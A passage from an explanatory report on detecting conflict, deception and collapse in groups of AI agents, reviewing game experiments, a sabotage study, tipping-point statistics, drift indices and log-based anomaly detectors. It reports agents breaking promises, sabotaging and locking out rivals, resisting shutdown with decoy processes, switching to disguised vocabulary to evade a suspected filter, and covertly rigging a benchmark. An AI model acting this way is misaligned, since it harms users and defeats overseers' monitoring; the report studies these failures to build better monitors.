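The method needs a written plan, which these agents produced because their instructions asked for one. Shi and colleagues caution that such a plan may not reflect the computation that drives the agent's choice. Agents may also write little about deceiving anyone. In their study of assigned promises, GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, it found little or no awareness of breaking a promise in the majority of cases. A monitor that searches for words like "deceive" would miss these cases. Comparing the planned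 action with the announced one works better because it doesn't depend on the agent admitting anything.

### Do misreports predict conflict?

The ten-round games come closest of these experiments to following a group from deception to breakdown, and they give little evidence that more lying leads to worse outcomes. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises and GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7%. Yet the Llama agents earned an average of 2.99, almost the maximum for a fully cooperative group, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00. The Llama agents broke their promises by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one.

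A fall in lying can be equally misleading. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, nearly all agents at first promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. But they were no more cooperative than before, and their payoffs had not changed.

Broken promises did the most harm when some agents believed them. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as non-binding. The gap appeared in the first round, so counting broken promises would have given no advance warning of it. The agents could not block or undo one another's work, so the games could not show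 whether exploitation leads to that kind of conflict.

In the bargaining experiment, too, the untrained agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of negotiations under every condition, despite all the misleading statements. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained one model to play both buyer and seller for profit. After training, its agents reached deals less often and its sellers were less honest. But the training also made the agents' offers more aggressive, which could explain the lost deals on its own.

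The matching experiment shows a clearer link between misreports and instability. Under deferred acceptance, honest lists always produce a stable matching, in which no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. An unstable matching therefore proves that at least one applicant misreported. In the worst case Hoshino and colleagues tested, 14% of matchings were unstable. The dissatisfied pairs would have had a reason to abandon their assignments, but the experiment ended before they could.

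### Predicting betrayal in Diplomacy

A study of people playing the board game Diplomacy offers a model for a better test. In the game, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can support one another's armies, so the record of moves shows who is helping whom and when an ally attacks.

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. They looked for friendships in which both players had repeatedly helped each other until one attacked the other. They paired each of these with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one of ten seasons or more, so without the pairing a program could have scored well at predicting betrayal just by counting seasons.

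The researchers used only messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim apparently suspected nothing. Players who later betrayed a friend were more positive than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. A statistical model using such cues correctly classified 57% of seasons as belonging to a friendship that ended in betrayal or one that lasted, compared with 52% by chance.

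Niculae and colleagues also tested whether the cues could predict when a betrayal was close. Among friendships that ended in betrayal, the model had to pick out the season just before the last friendly act, and such seasons made up 14% of the total. Its F1 score was 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for an alarm that sounded every season. Of the false alarms, 39% were only slightly early, coming within two seasons of the last friendly act. A season lasted nine days on average, so a correct warning would have left time to prepare, but the signal was too weak for most players to justify breaking an alliance.

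The cues may not carry over to AI agents, many of which are polite and positive by default, but the study's design could. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game. Each model keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other player, from enemy to ally. Researchers could use these records to test whether a false promise, or a mismatch between a model's diary and its messages, predicts an attack several turns later.

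Such a test would have to account for invalid orders and army size. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some broken promises would be mistakes rather than betrayals. Players also tended to rate a rival lower as its army grew, whether or not it had lied. A fair comparison would match players on army size as well as alliance length.

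## Escalation between agents with incompatible goals

In most of the games and negotiations described so far, an agent could lie, stall or hold out for a better deal, but it could not damage another agent's work. Anthropic lifted that restriction in an experiment published in August 2026, giving agents administrator rights on a shared machine and instructions that could not all be carried out.

### Three agents and one program

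Each episode began with three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held an application's backend (the part users don't see), written in Python. Each agent had instructions to rewrite the backend in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Nobody told the agents about one another. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

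The final backend could use only one language, so at most one agent could carry out its instructions. As the agents replaced one another's versions, those running on every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They then began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. The sabotage grew more aggressive over time, and some of the code could copy itself.

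Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the fight ended. An episode ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in writing, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or were among the dozens still unsettled after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

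### A fight that nobody planned

Agents can also fight even when their instructions don't conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes such a case from internal use. Several agents were solving maths problems, and a software fault sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared request limit. Many of the agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some launched decoy processes or gave their programs misleading names.

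The maths problems did not set the agents against one another, so a check for contradictory instructions would have found nothing. Some agents also wrongly decided that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and stopping their programs, and they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A monitor that searched their reasoning for complaints about other agents could have missed these agents, and the new vocabulary would have made their reasoning harder to search for anything else.

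Anthropic says such fights are very rare, and it found only this one while monitoring most of its internal traffic. The monitoring ran offline, so it was not designed to warn anyone in time to intervene.

### Candidate signals

The planned fights suggest three warning signs: agents repeatedly reversing the same change, changing one another's permissions, and attributing hostile motives to others in their reasoning. Anthropic did not test whether any of these predicts a fight. It says the set-up consistently led to fights, so there was no group of peaceful episodes in which to count false alarms. A test would need comparison runs in which three agents work on the same machine with compatible tasks.

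A **reversal** occurs when an agent restores its own version after another agent has replaced it. Suppose the live version of a program changes in the order Rust, Go, TypeScript, Rust, Go, Rust. In the first three changes, each agent installs its version for the first time, so only the last three are reversals. An alarm set to sound at the second reversal would go off at the fifth change.

People working on shared software often undo a change that caused a fault, so a single reversal is ordinary. Repeated reversals of the same thing are harder to attribute to routine fixes. Counting them also shows who is undoing whose work, which the share of changes that get merged does not. But a falling count doesn't necessarily mean the conflict has ended, because it also falls when one agent locks the others out and they can no longer reverse its changes. The count also depends on knowing which agent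 made each change. Agents can corrupt that record by disguising their programs as someone else's, so it should come from a system they can't edit.

Changes to another agent's permissions are easy to log and probably uncommon in routine work. But in Anthropic's experiment, a lockout defines an ending by force, so an alarm triggered by a lockout detects that ending instead of predicting it. An agent's reasoning might give a little more notice. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access, called the idea "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues, and weighed it against an endless fight over which version was live.

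An agent that believes others are obstructing it on purpose may be about to retaliate, so this belief could warn of the first act of sabotage. It is unlikely to predict how the conflict will end, because every model formed it quickly, including Mythos 5, which nearly always made peace. A more informative sign might be the belief that the others are simply following different instructions, since agents that recognised this sometimes stopped escalating and negotiated.

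The useful lead time for any of these signals is the time between the signal and the first serious damage. Anthropic instead gives the time until each fight was settled. An operator who stepped in just before a truce might be too late to prevent the worst sabotage.

Some conflicts escalate without reversals, lockouts or hostile language. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer has one agent that must keep products in stock and another that must limit the money tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent marks every order "critical", and the cash agent then requires the finance chief to approve anything above $10,000. The stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents may be meeting their own targets while the company loses its bulk discounts.

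For cases like this, the report suggests having a language model label each change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or an attempt to get around a rule. A rising share of adversarial changes would be the warning sign. The report also proposes tracking how often agents reach an impasse and whether they resolve it by negotiation or coercion. These ideas are reasonable, but the report does not test them.

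### Conditions known before the run

Anyone who compared the three agents' instructions before Anthropic's experiment began could have expected trouble. Conflicting instructions are a risk condition, meaning a feature of the set-up that affects how often groups fail. Using the same model for every agent is another. Signals that arise during a run help to show which of the groups with a given set-up will fail.

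An operator who knows about a risk condition can change the design, for example by giving each agent its own workspace. Only a signal monitored while the agents run can protect against conditions nobody knew about, such as the accidentally shared folder.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of risk conditions in a simple war game. In each period, two agents separately chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best outcome for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while doing nothing. Games without an attack stopped after ten periods, but in the baseline version the agents knew only that the number of periods was unknown.

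Three other versions each changed one condition. One added a third agent, one told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, and one let them send public messages. Each of four models played each of the four versions 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table gives the share of games that ended in war, with rates for individual models calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

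| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

When agents know which period is the last, backward induction leads to war. In period 10 there is no future cooperation to protect, so each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so there is no cooperation to protect in period 9 either, and the same is true of every earlier period back to period 1. Some agents wrote out this reasoning before attacking. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline games but attacked in all 20 games with a known end, so a model's peaceful record under one condition can be a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

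Signals tracked during play would have been almost useless in these games because 51 of the 52 baseline wars began in period 1, before there was any behaviour to observe. Across all four versions, 203 of the 231 wars began in period 1, so a signal based on earlier periods could have warned of at most 12% of them. Wars that start this early would also leave no time for the statistical signs of a tipping point to build up.

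Among games still peaceful after period 1, war broke out later in 1 of 29 baseline games, 1 of 47 games with messages, and all 20 games with a known end. Early-warning signs could therefore add little to predictions except in the three-agent games, where war broke out later in 6 of 21.

Whether agents could exchange messages also seems to have been a risk condition. Chupilkin argues that messages helped agents build trust and propose rules, such as announcing an attack one period ahead. But agents could not read one another's messages until the period after they were sent, and the whole reduction in wars, from 51 to 33, came in period 1. Knowing that they could exchange messages, or writing one, must have made the agents less likely to attack before they had read any.

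The wars that remained were also more one-sided. Both agents attacked at once in 27 baseline wars but in only 7 of the wars with messages, while the number with a single attacker rose from 25 to 27. A signal that required both sides to become more hostile would therefore have missed most of the wars with messages.

The agents' written reasoning is another possible signal. Based on recurring phrases, Chupilkin classed 27.9% of baseline reasoning entries as precautionary or pre-emptive, compared with 34.4% in three-agent games. These shares mostly describe peaceful games, because a baseline game with ten peaceful periods produced 20 entries, while one with a war in period 1 produced two. The instructions also asked for the action first and the reasoning last, so the reasoning may partly justify a choice the agent had already made. Chupilkin left to future work how reasoning changes in games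 that go from peace to war, which is the question most relevant to early warning.

An operator can combine a risk condition with a running signal by using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds after the signal = odds before × (rate of the signal in failing runs / rate of the signal in sound runs).

Suppose a signal is three times as common in runs that end in war as in peaceful ones. If 65% of runs end in war, the signal raises the probability of war to 85%. If 42.5% do, it raises the probability to 69%. If only one run in 10,000 ends in a fight, it raises the probability to about three in 10,000, and nearly every alarm is false. The internal incident at Anthropic suggests that real deployments may be closer to the last case.

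Rates from such games should not be applied to real systems. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's greed in a simplified prisoner's dilemma may not predict how it would negotiate over real resources. Chupilkin's instructions to the agents also ranked a successful attack as the best outcome, and all four models are now old. The effects of changing a condition may hold up better than the rates, since adding a third agent or a known end point never made any of the four models more peaceful.

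Reid and colleagues also suggest testing whether an agent prefers its own gain or the group's, and describe the results as early indicators of misaligned behaviour. A result obtained before deployment is a risk condition. It could help an operator choose a model but can't show when a particular group is about to come into conflict.

### Do more capable models fight less?

Anthropic's results seem to support the idea that conflict will fade as models improve. The newest model in its experiment nearly always made peace, and the two oldest rarely did. Anthropic thinks the difference depends partly on whether a model considers how the other agents see the situation. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating.

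The 98% truce rate describes how fights ended, not how many there were or how much damage they did. All the models sabotaged one another, and the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict. Some episodes counted as truces even though one agent had won by force and held full control for a time before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that the Mythos models were not strictly better at avoiding conflict, and that more capable models can also use force faster.

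The accuracy of a lockout alarm depends on what it is meant to detect. As a prediction that a fight will never be settled, it would be wrong in nearly all Mythos 5 episodes, because only two or three of the 120 ended in anything other than a truce. But it would correctly flag an agent taking control of a machine in many of the same episodes, and most operators would presumably want to know about that whether or not the agents apologised later.

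A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest over which language made the program perform best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let the others notice. The losing agents then handed over the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions. A monitor that checked only for hostility would have classed the outcome as peaceful.

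In the war games, by contrast, the more capable model attacked more often. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini in 75%. Attacking was a reasonable choice under those rules, particularly when the agents knew which period was last, and a model that is better at backward induction has more reason to attack first. More capable models might therefore be better at ending conflicts that hurt everyone, but also quicker to start conflicts that benefit the attacker.

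Differences in training could also explain much of the pattern. In Vending Bench Arena, a test Anderson discusses in which agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied to others, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson expects that more competitive training could increase conflict, and that training agents to resist exploitation could make them less willing to give up their goals. A later, more capable model could therefore be more aggressive than its predecessor.

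The three agents in each of Anthropic's episodes were also copies of one model, and a truce required all three to agree. Mythos 5 agents may find it easy to reach a truce with agents that reason as they do. The experiment did not test how they would fare against an Opus 4.6 agent that kept escalating.

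## Gradual drift and tipping points

Most of the wars in Chupilkin's games began in the first period, before an observer had anything to measure. Other failures develop over dozens or hundreds of steps. A group may drift a little further from its normal behaviour each day, or it may look steady until a small disturbance tips it into a different state. Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for warning signs of such sudden shifts, and a few researchers have begun to apply their methods to AI agents.

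Agent groups can shift abruptly. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had large populations of language-model agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, their choices snowballed, and the results depended less and less on the songs' own appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to herding than people, and their cascades were less likely to correct themselves.

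### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a level of stress beyond which a system can't stay in its usual state. A lake may stay clear for years as nutrients wash into it, then turn murky and full of algae once the nutrient load crosses a threshold. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) argues that very different systems behave alike as they approach some of these thresholds. In particular, they take longer to recover from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down.

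A simple equation shows why. Let x be the state of the system, and suppose it changes at the rate

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), with c > 0 and b > a.

The system can rest at a or b. If a disturbance pushes x slightly above a, the right-hand side is negative and x falls back, but if it pushes x above b, the right-hand side is positive and x keeps growing. So a is the normal state, and b is the edge of the region from which the system can recover. Close to a, a disturbance shrinks at a rate of c(b − a). As stress brings a and b closer together, this rate falls, reaching zero at the tipping point, where they meet.

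An operator could measure recovery directly by disturbing a system slightly and timing its return. But small disturbances happen all the time anyway, so an observer can also look for slow recovery in ordinary fluctuations. Let yₙ be the system's deviation from normal at step n. Suppose each deviation equals a fraction φ of the last one plus fresh random noise εₙ with variance σ²:

yₙ₊₁ = φyₙ + εₙ, with φ between 0 and 1.

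When recovery is slow, more of each deviation remains at the next step, so φ approaches 1 near the tipping point. This has three measurable effects.

- Disturbances last longer. Without new noise, a fraction φᵏ of a deviation remains after k steps, so its half-life is k = log 0.5 / log φ.
- The variance rises. The noise is independent of earlier deviations, so a settled system has a variance V that satisfies V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²).
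- Successive deviations become more alike. The covariance of yₙ₊₁ and yₙ is φV, and dividing by V gives a correlation of φ.

| φ (step-to-step correlation) | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

To use this on a group of agents, an observer has to choose a quantity to track. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) uses the disagreement between coordinating agents. In its mathematical model, as the coupling between the agents nears a critical strength, disagreement fades more slowly and the correlation between its values at successive steps approaches 1. The model does not show whether language-model agents behave the same way.

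### A simulated community of agents

In *Human Values Matter* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for critical slowing down in a simulated community called CIVA. Its standard version has three factories and 25 residents, each an agent running on GPT-4o. A resident uses about one unit of resources a day and starts with seven to nine, so it can survive for about a week without income. Factories are inefficient when they have few workers and give each worker less when they are crowded. At full capacity, the three factories would at first produce about 25 units a day, just enough for the original residents. Residents can also explore, send messages, give resources away and attack one another.

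The researchers changed the agents' values by adding a few sentences to their instructions. They took ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power and tradition, and had GPT-4o write one text endorsing each value and another rejecting it. The text rejecting benevolence told agents to focus on their own advantage and disregard others' well-being. It had a much larger effect than the text endorsing benevolence. On a questionnaire, it lowered GPT-4o's benevolence score from 5.5 out of 6 to 1.2, while the endorsing text raised the score to 5.9.

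When all the agents rejected benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasizing power kept the population small, and rejecting tradition made it boom briefly before settling.

Zhang and colleagues then varied how common a value was, assigning it to each agent with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The average population sometimes changed abruptly from one level to the next. In the main text, they report the jump at around 25% for agents that rejected benevolence and around 75% for agents that emphasised power. In the appendix, however, they describe abrupt changes near 50% for benevolence and tradition, and say that the power communities nearly died out at about 50%.

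These results are too coarse to locate a threshold. Each level had three runs, each starting with 15 residents, so a 25% setting could easily produce two affected agents in one run and six in another. With only five levels, a steep but smooth response would look much like a jump. The share of agents with a given value is also a risk condition fixed before the run starts, so a jump between settings does not show a sudden shift within a community.

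To test for critical slowing down, the researchers set the probability at 50% and started communities with between 3 and 33 residents. They first estimated how the population tended to change at each size. This gave a stable size that communities returned to and a lower, unstable size below which they tended to die out. The gap between the two measures how much loss a community can absorb. They then calculated the correlation between the population's deviations from its average on successive days.

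| Value that about half the agents rejected | Gap between stable and unstable size (residents) | Day-to-day correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The order fits the theory, since communities with a smaller gap had a higher correlation. But the study only compares conditions, and each correlation pools many days from runs that did not collapse, so the figures can't show whether the correlation rises before a collapse within a run. They also don't provide a lead time or a false-alarm rate. At most, an operator could infer from them that a community whose agents disregard one another is fragile, which the operator could have guessed from the instructions.

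The correlations may also reflect something other than slow recovery. By the half-life formula, a correlation of 0.985 means a disturbance takes 46 days to halve, and 0.993 means 99 days, but the simulations lasted only 50 or 100 days. Head counts change little from one day to the next, and many communities started far from their stable size. A long climb or decline towards that size would raise the correlation in any condition.

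Evidence from single agents suggests that a test within runs would be harder to pass. In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2026) reconstructed what agents seemed to believe about a task and compared this with the true state. In a controlled puzzle, the amount of injected stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979, but pressure that arose naturally during runs was only a modest predictor of later failure. An indicator that performs very well under controlled stress can therefore be of little use in ordinary runs.

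### Collapses that give no warning

Critical slowing down can provide a warning only if stress builds slowly enough to affect the fluctuations. A sudden shock, such as a shared database going offline or an attacker slipping a malicious message into a group's forum, may not be preceded by any change in the agents' behaviour. Stress that grows quickly can also push a group past the threshold before enough measurements have accumulated to detect it.

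Groups can also tip by chance, when a run of random fluctuations pushes a stable system past its tipping point. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) acknowledges that such shifts may never be detectable in advance. Hashemi and colleagues' song cascades may be an example, since their outcomes were unpredictable, but a gradual loss of stability could also have caused them.

Short records are probably the most common obstacle to using early-warning indicators in agent groups. With n observations, the typical error in an estimated step-to-step correlation is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), where φ is the true correlation. If φ is 0.5, the error is about 0.12 with 50 observations and 0.27 with ten, so ten rounds with one observation each would not reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. Debates of three to five rounds are far too short to estimate the correlation usefully.

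For large groups, comparing many agents at one moment may avoid this problem. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) recommends subtracting each member's baseline first. Suppose three agents normally send 10, 50 and 90 messages a day because they have different roles, and now send 12, 45 and 99. The changes are +2, −5 and +9. The signal is the variance of these changes, because the variance of the raw counts would mostly reflect the agents' roles.

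In simulations on 40 networks, this signal rose on average towards the tipping point under all ten sets of conditions, and it still worked when up to 80% of the members were unobserved. The raw variance sometimes fell as the tipping point approached. The networks in the paper's examples had between 29 and 6,927 members, so the method seems better suited to a swarm of 80 coding agents than to a debate among five, though it has not been tested on either.

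An observer may also be watching the wrong quantity. In a system with many variables, recovery may slow in only one combination of them. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built fairly simple ecological models in which, for this reason, the usual signals did not appear before a collapse. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) similarly finds that stable movement in other combinations of variables can hide the rise in variance and correlation. In an agent group, trust might take longer to recover after each broken promise while the number of messages looked normal.

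### Warnings without a collapse

The variance can rise when no tipping point is near. In the model above, suppose φ stays at 0.5 but the noise doubles in size, perhaps because the group's tasks have become more varied. The noise variance is then four times as large, and the variance of the deviations rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original σ². Increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.9 would have almost the same effect. The correlation distinguishes the two cases, because it stays at 0.5 when only the noise changes.

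A stricter test checks whether the rise in variance is accelerating, as it should near a tipping point. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) describes a method that raises an alarm only when an accelerating curve fits the data much better than a straight line at three consecutive levels of stress. In 100 simulated runs of one system, the alarm always came before the tipping point. However, the method requires the stress level to be known, and Masuda used 100 measurements at each level. An operator of an agent group would seldom know the stress level or have that many measurements.

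Even good tests can fail on the wrong type of system. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip. Financial markets are another example, relevant to groups of trading agents. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before every known crash it examined, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed.

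### Studying only the cases that collapsed

Suppose researchers collect records of ten agent groups that collapsed and find that variance and correlation rose beforehand in eight of them. Groups that collapsed purely by chance could produce a similar result, so this finding is weaker support for the method than it appears.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations in which births and deaths were random and a population that fell below a certain size tended to die out. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 eventually collapsed by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and correlation were more likely to show a rising trend than in the simulations as a whole.

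A stable population tends to return to its normal size, so it can cross the threshold only by taking many steps in the same direction in quick succession. Such a streak makes neighbouring measurements more alike and spreads them over a wider range, which raises both indicators even though recovery has not slowed.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that these signals were not correct warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still unlikely to cross the threshold when the signal appeared. An observer who acted on the same pattern in other populations would mostly be reacting to fluctuations that were about to reverse. The title refers to the prosecutor's fallacy, the claim that a defendant must be guilty because few innocent people would match the evidence. In a large city, several innocent people may match it. Likewise, a pattern that is common among collapsed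 groups may also be common among groups that will not collapse.

Agent researchers can avoid this error more easily than ecologists because they can run the same set-up many times and keep every run. They still risk it when they use collections of failures, such as the logs from 127 systems that researchers used to study which agent caused a failure. *Human Values Matter* has the opposite problem because its correlations leave out the runs that collapsed.

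### A negative result from beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used records from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five had a heavy infestation of parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors measured the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The study used temperature because a healthy colony keeps it stable and counting the bees directly is slow and invasive.

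Mathematical models of bee colonies had a tipping point with critical slowing down, so the theory seemed to apply. But in simulations of one model, a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers took samples. The signal became detectable only after about 1,600 days.

The results for the real hives were no more encouraging. The table gives each indicator's AUROC for distinguishing collapsing hives from surviving ones, based on how consistently the indicator rose (or fell, in the case of the mean).

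| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Step-to-step correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose in the infested hives, but these trends were also common in healthy hives, so looking only at the infested ones could have made the method seem to work. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, and even that was weak. With five hives in each group, there are only 25 pairs of one infested and one healthy hive to rank, so an AUROC of 0.66 means ranking about four more pairs correctly than guessing would.

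Proverbio and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Temperature was a poor measure of a colony's strength, and sometimes stayed level while the colony shrank. Its fluctuations were already strongly correlated long before any collapse, so the correlation had little room to rise. The infestation may also have worsened too quickly for the theory to hold.

All three problems could arise with agents. Message counts may be a poor measure of cooperation, an agent that rereads its own earlier output will tend to repeat itself, and a fault can spread through a shared folder in minutes. The bee results also suggest comparing any tipping-point indicator with a simple baseline. In the CIVA community, for example, the correlation would have to predict collapse better than the number of surviving residents does.

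### Slow drift

Before looking for critical slowing down, researchers usually remove any gradual trend from the data so that only the fluctuations remain. Proverbio and colleagues did this with the hive temperatures. But someone worried about slow drift needs to measure that trend. A group can drift a long way from what its owners want without nearing any threshold. For example, an agent that writes financial reports might put slightly less emphasis on risk each week without any single report looking wrong.

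Checking actions one at a time can miss gradual drift. Song and Cai scored agents separately on whether each action was valid and on how accurate their overall picture of the task was. On one set of assistant tasks, the gap between the two scores reached 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions. Neither score can exceed 1, so the agents' picture of the task scored at most 0.143 at that point, even though most of their actions were valid.

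*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that compares a group's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. The index combines 12 measures in four categories.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of answers to equivalent requests; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | choice of tools; order of use; settings |
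| Coordination | 0.25 | share of decisions with unanimous or large-majority support; messages needed to hand over a task; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | length of outputs; new types of error; share of interactions that need human correction |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. If R, T, C and B are the averages of the three measures in each category,

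ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B.

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. After that, a monitor computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. A group with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 has an index of 0.725, which would trigger an alarm if it stayed there for three windows.

The averaging can hide a serious problem in one category. If coordination broke down completely and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm would not sound. Human correction accounts for only a third of the last category, so if people had to correct every interaction, that measure alone would lower the index by 0.07. An operator would do better to also set a separate limit for each measure.

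The index also treats any change as a loss of stability. A group that finds a quicker way to use its tools would score worse, and a group that was faulty from the start could keep a high score. More agreement counts as better coordination, so premature consensus would raise a group's score.

Rath's evidence comes only from 847 simulated workflows. Stable groups had a success rate of 87.3%, compared with 50.6% for groups that had drifted, and conflicts between agents rose from 0.08 to 0.47 per task. The simulation's own settings determined which outputs counted as correct, so these figures reflect its assumptions rather than confirm them. Drift is also partly linked to worse results by definition. Human corrections rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task in drifting groups, but the rate of human correction is one of the 12 measures in the index that defines drift.

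The index is therefore a proposal that nobody has tested on real runs, and its weights and 0.75 threshold have no empirical basis yet. The simulation also doesn't help an operator decide which measures to watch first, because over 500 interactions the fastest-declining category fell by 46% and the one Rath describes as the most resilient fell by 45%.

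## Anomaly detection and failure prediction in running systems

Rath's index uses 12 measures chosen in advance. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them, so it might catch problems that nobody thought to define. A failure predictor learns from labelled examples of failed runs. Both take the group's activity log as input.

### How a log becomes data

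Common toolkits for building agent groups can record an event whenever an agent starts or finishes, calls its language model, or uses a tool. The table shows the log of an invented run in which a manager, a researcher and a writer plan a ferry trip.

| Second | Agent | Event | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manager | model call | 400 | asks the researcher for ferry times |
| 3 | Researcher | tool use | | searches the web for a timetable |
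| 5 | Researcher | model call | 900 | sends the times to the writer |
| 11 | Writer | model call | 700 | drafts the itinerary |
| 15 | | run ends | | |

Software can turn this log into numbers in several ways. Event features are counts and durations, such as the one tool and 900 tokens the researcher used and the eight seconds it took. A message embedding is a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning. An interaction graph treats the agents and tools as nodes and each message or tool call as an edge from one node to another. In this log, edges run from the manager to the researcher, and from the researcher to the search tool and the writer.

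If the researcher agent gets stuck and searches 40 times, the event features and the graph both change sharply. But if it misreads the timetable and reports that the last ferry leaves at 19:00 instead of 17:00, the features and the graph stay the same, and the embedding of the message probably barely changes. The log looks like that of any other run, even though the writer agent then plans a trip that strands the traveller.

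### LumiMAS: learning normal behaviour

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, built a detector that uses both event features and message embeddings. It relies on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder that has seen only normal runs rebuilds normal runs well and unusual ones badly. The rebuilding error therefore serves as an anomaly score:

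error = 1/n · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is one of n features and x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt value.

Suppose the autoencoder uses only two features, tokens and running time, each expressed as a multiple of its usual value. In normal runs they rise and fall together, so the autoencoder can store both as a single number. It rebuilds a long run with values (2, 2) with no error. A run with values (1, 3) used the usual number of tokens but took three times as long. The closest pair that fits the learned pattern is (2, 2), so the error is (1 + 1)/2, or 1. The error can be large even when neither value is extreme, if the combination is unusual.

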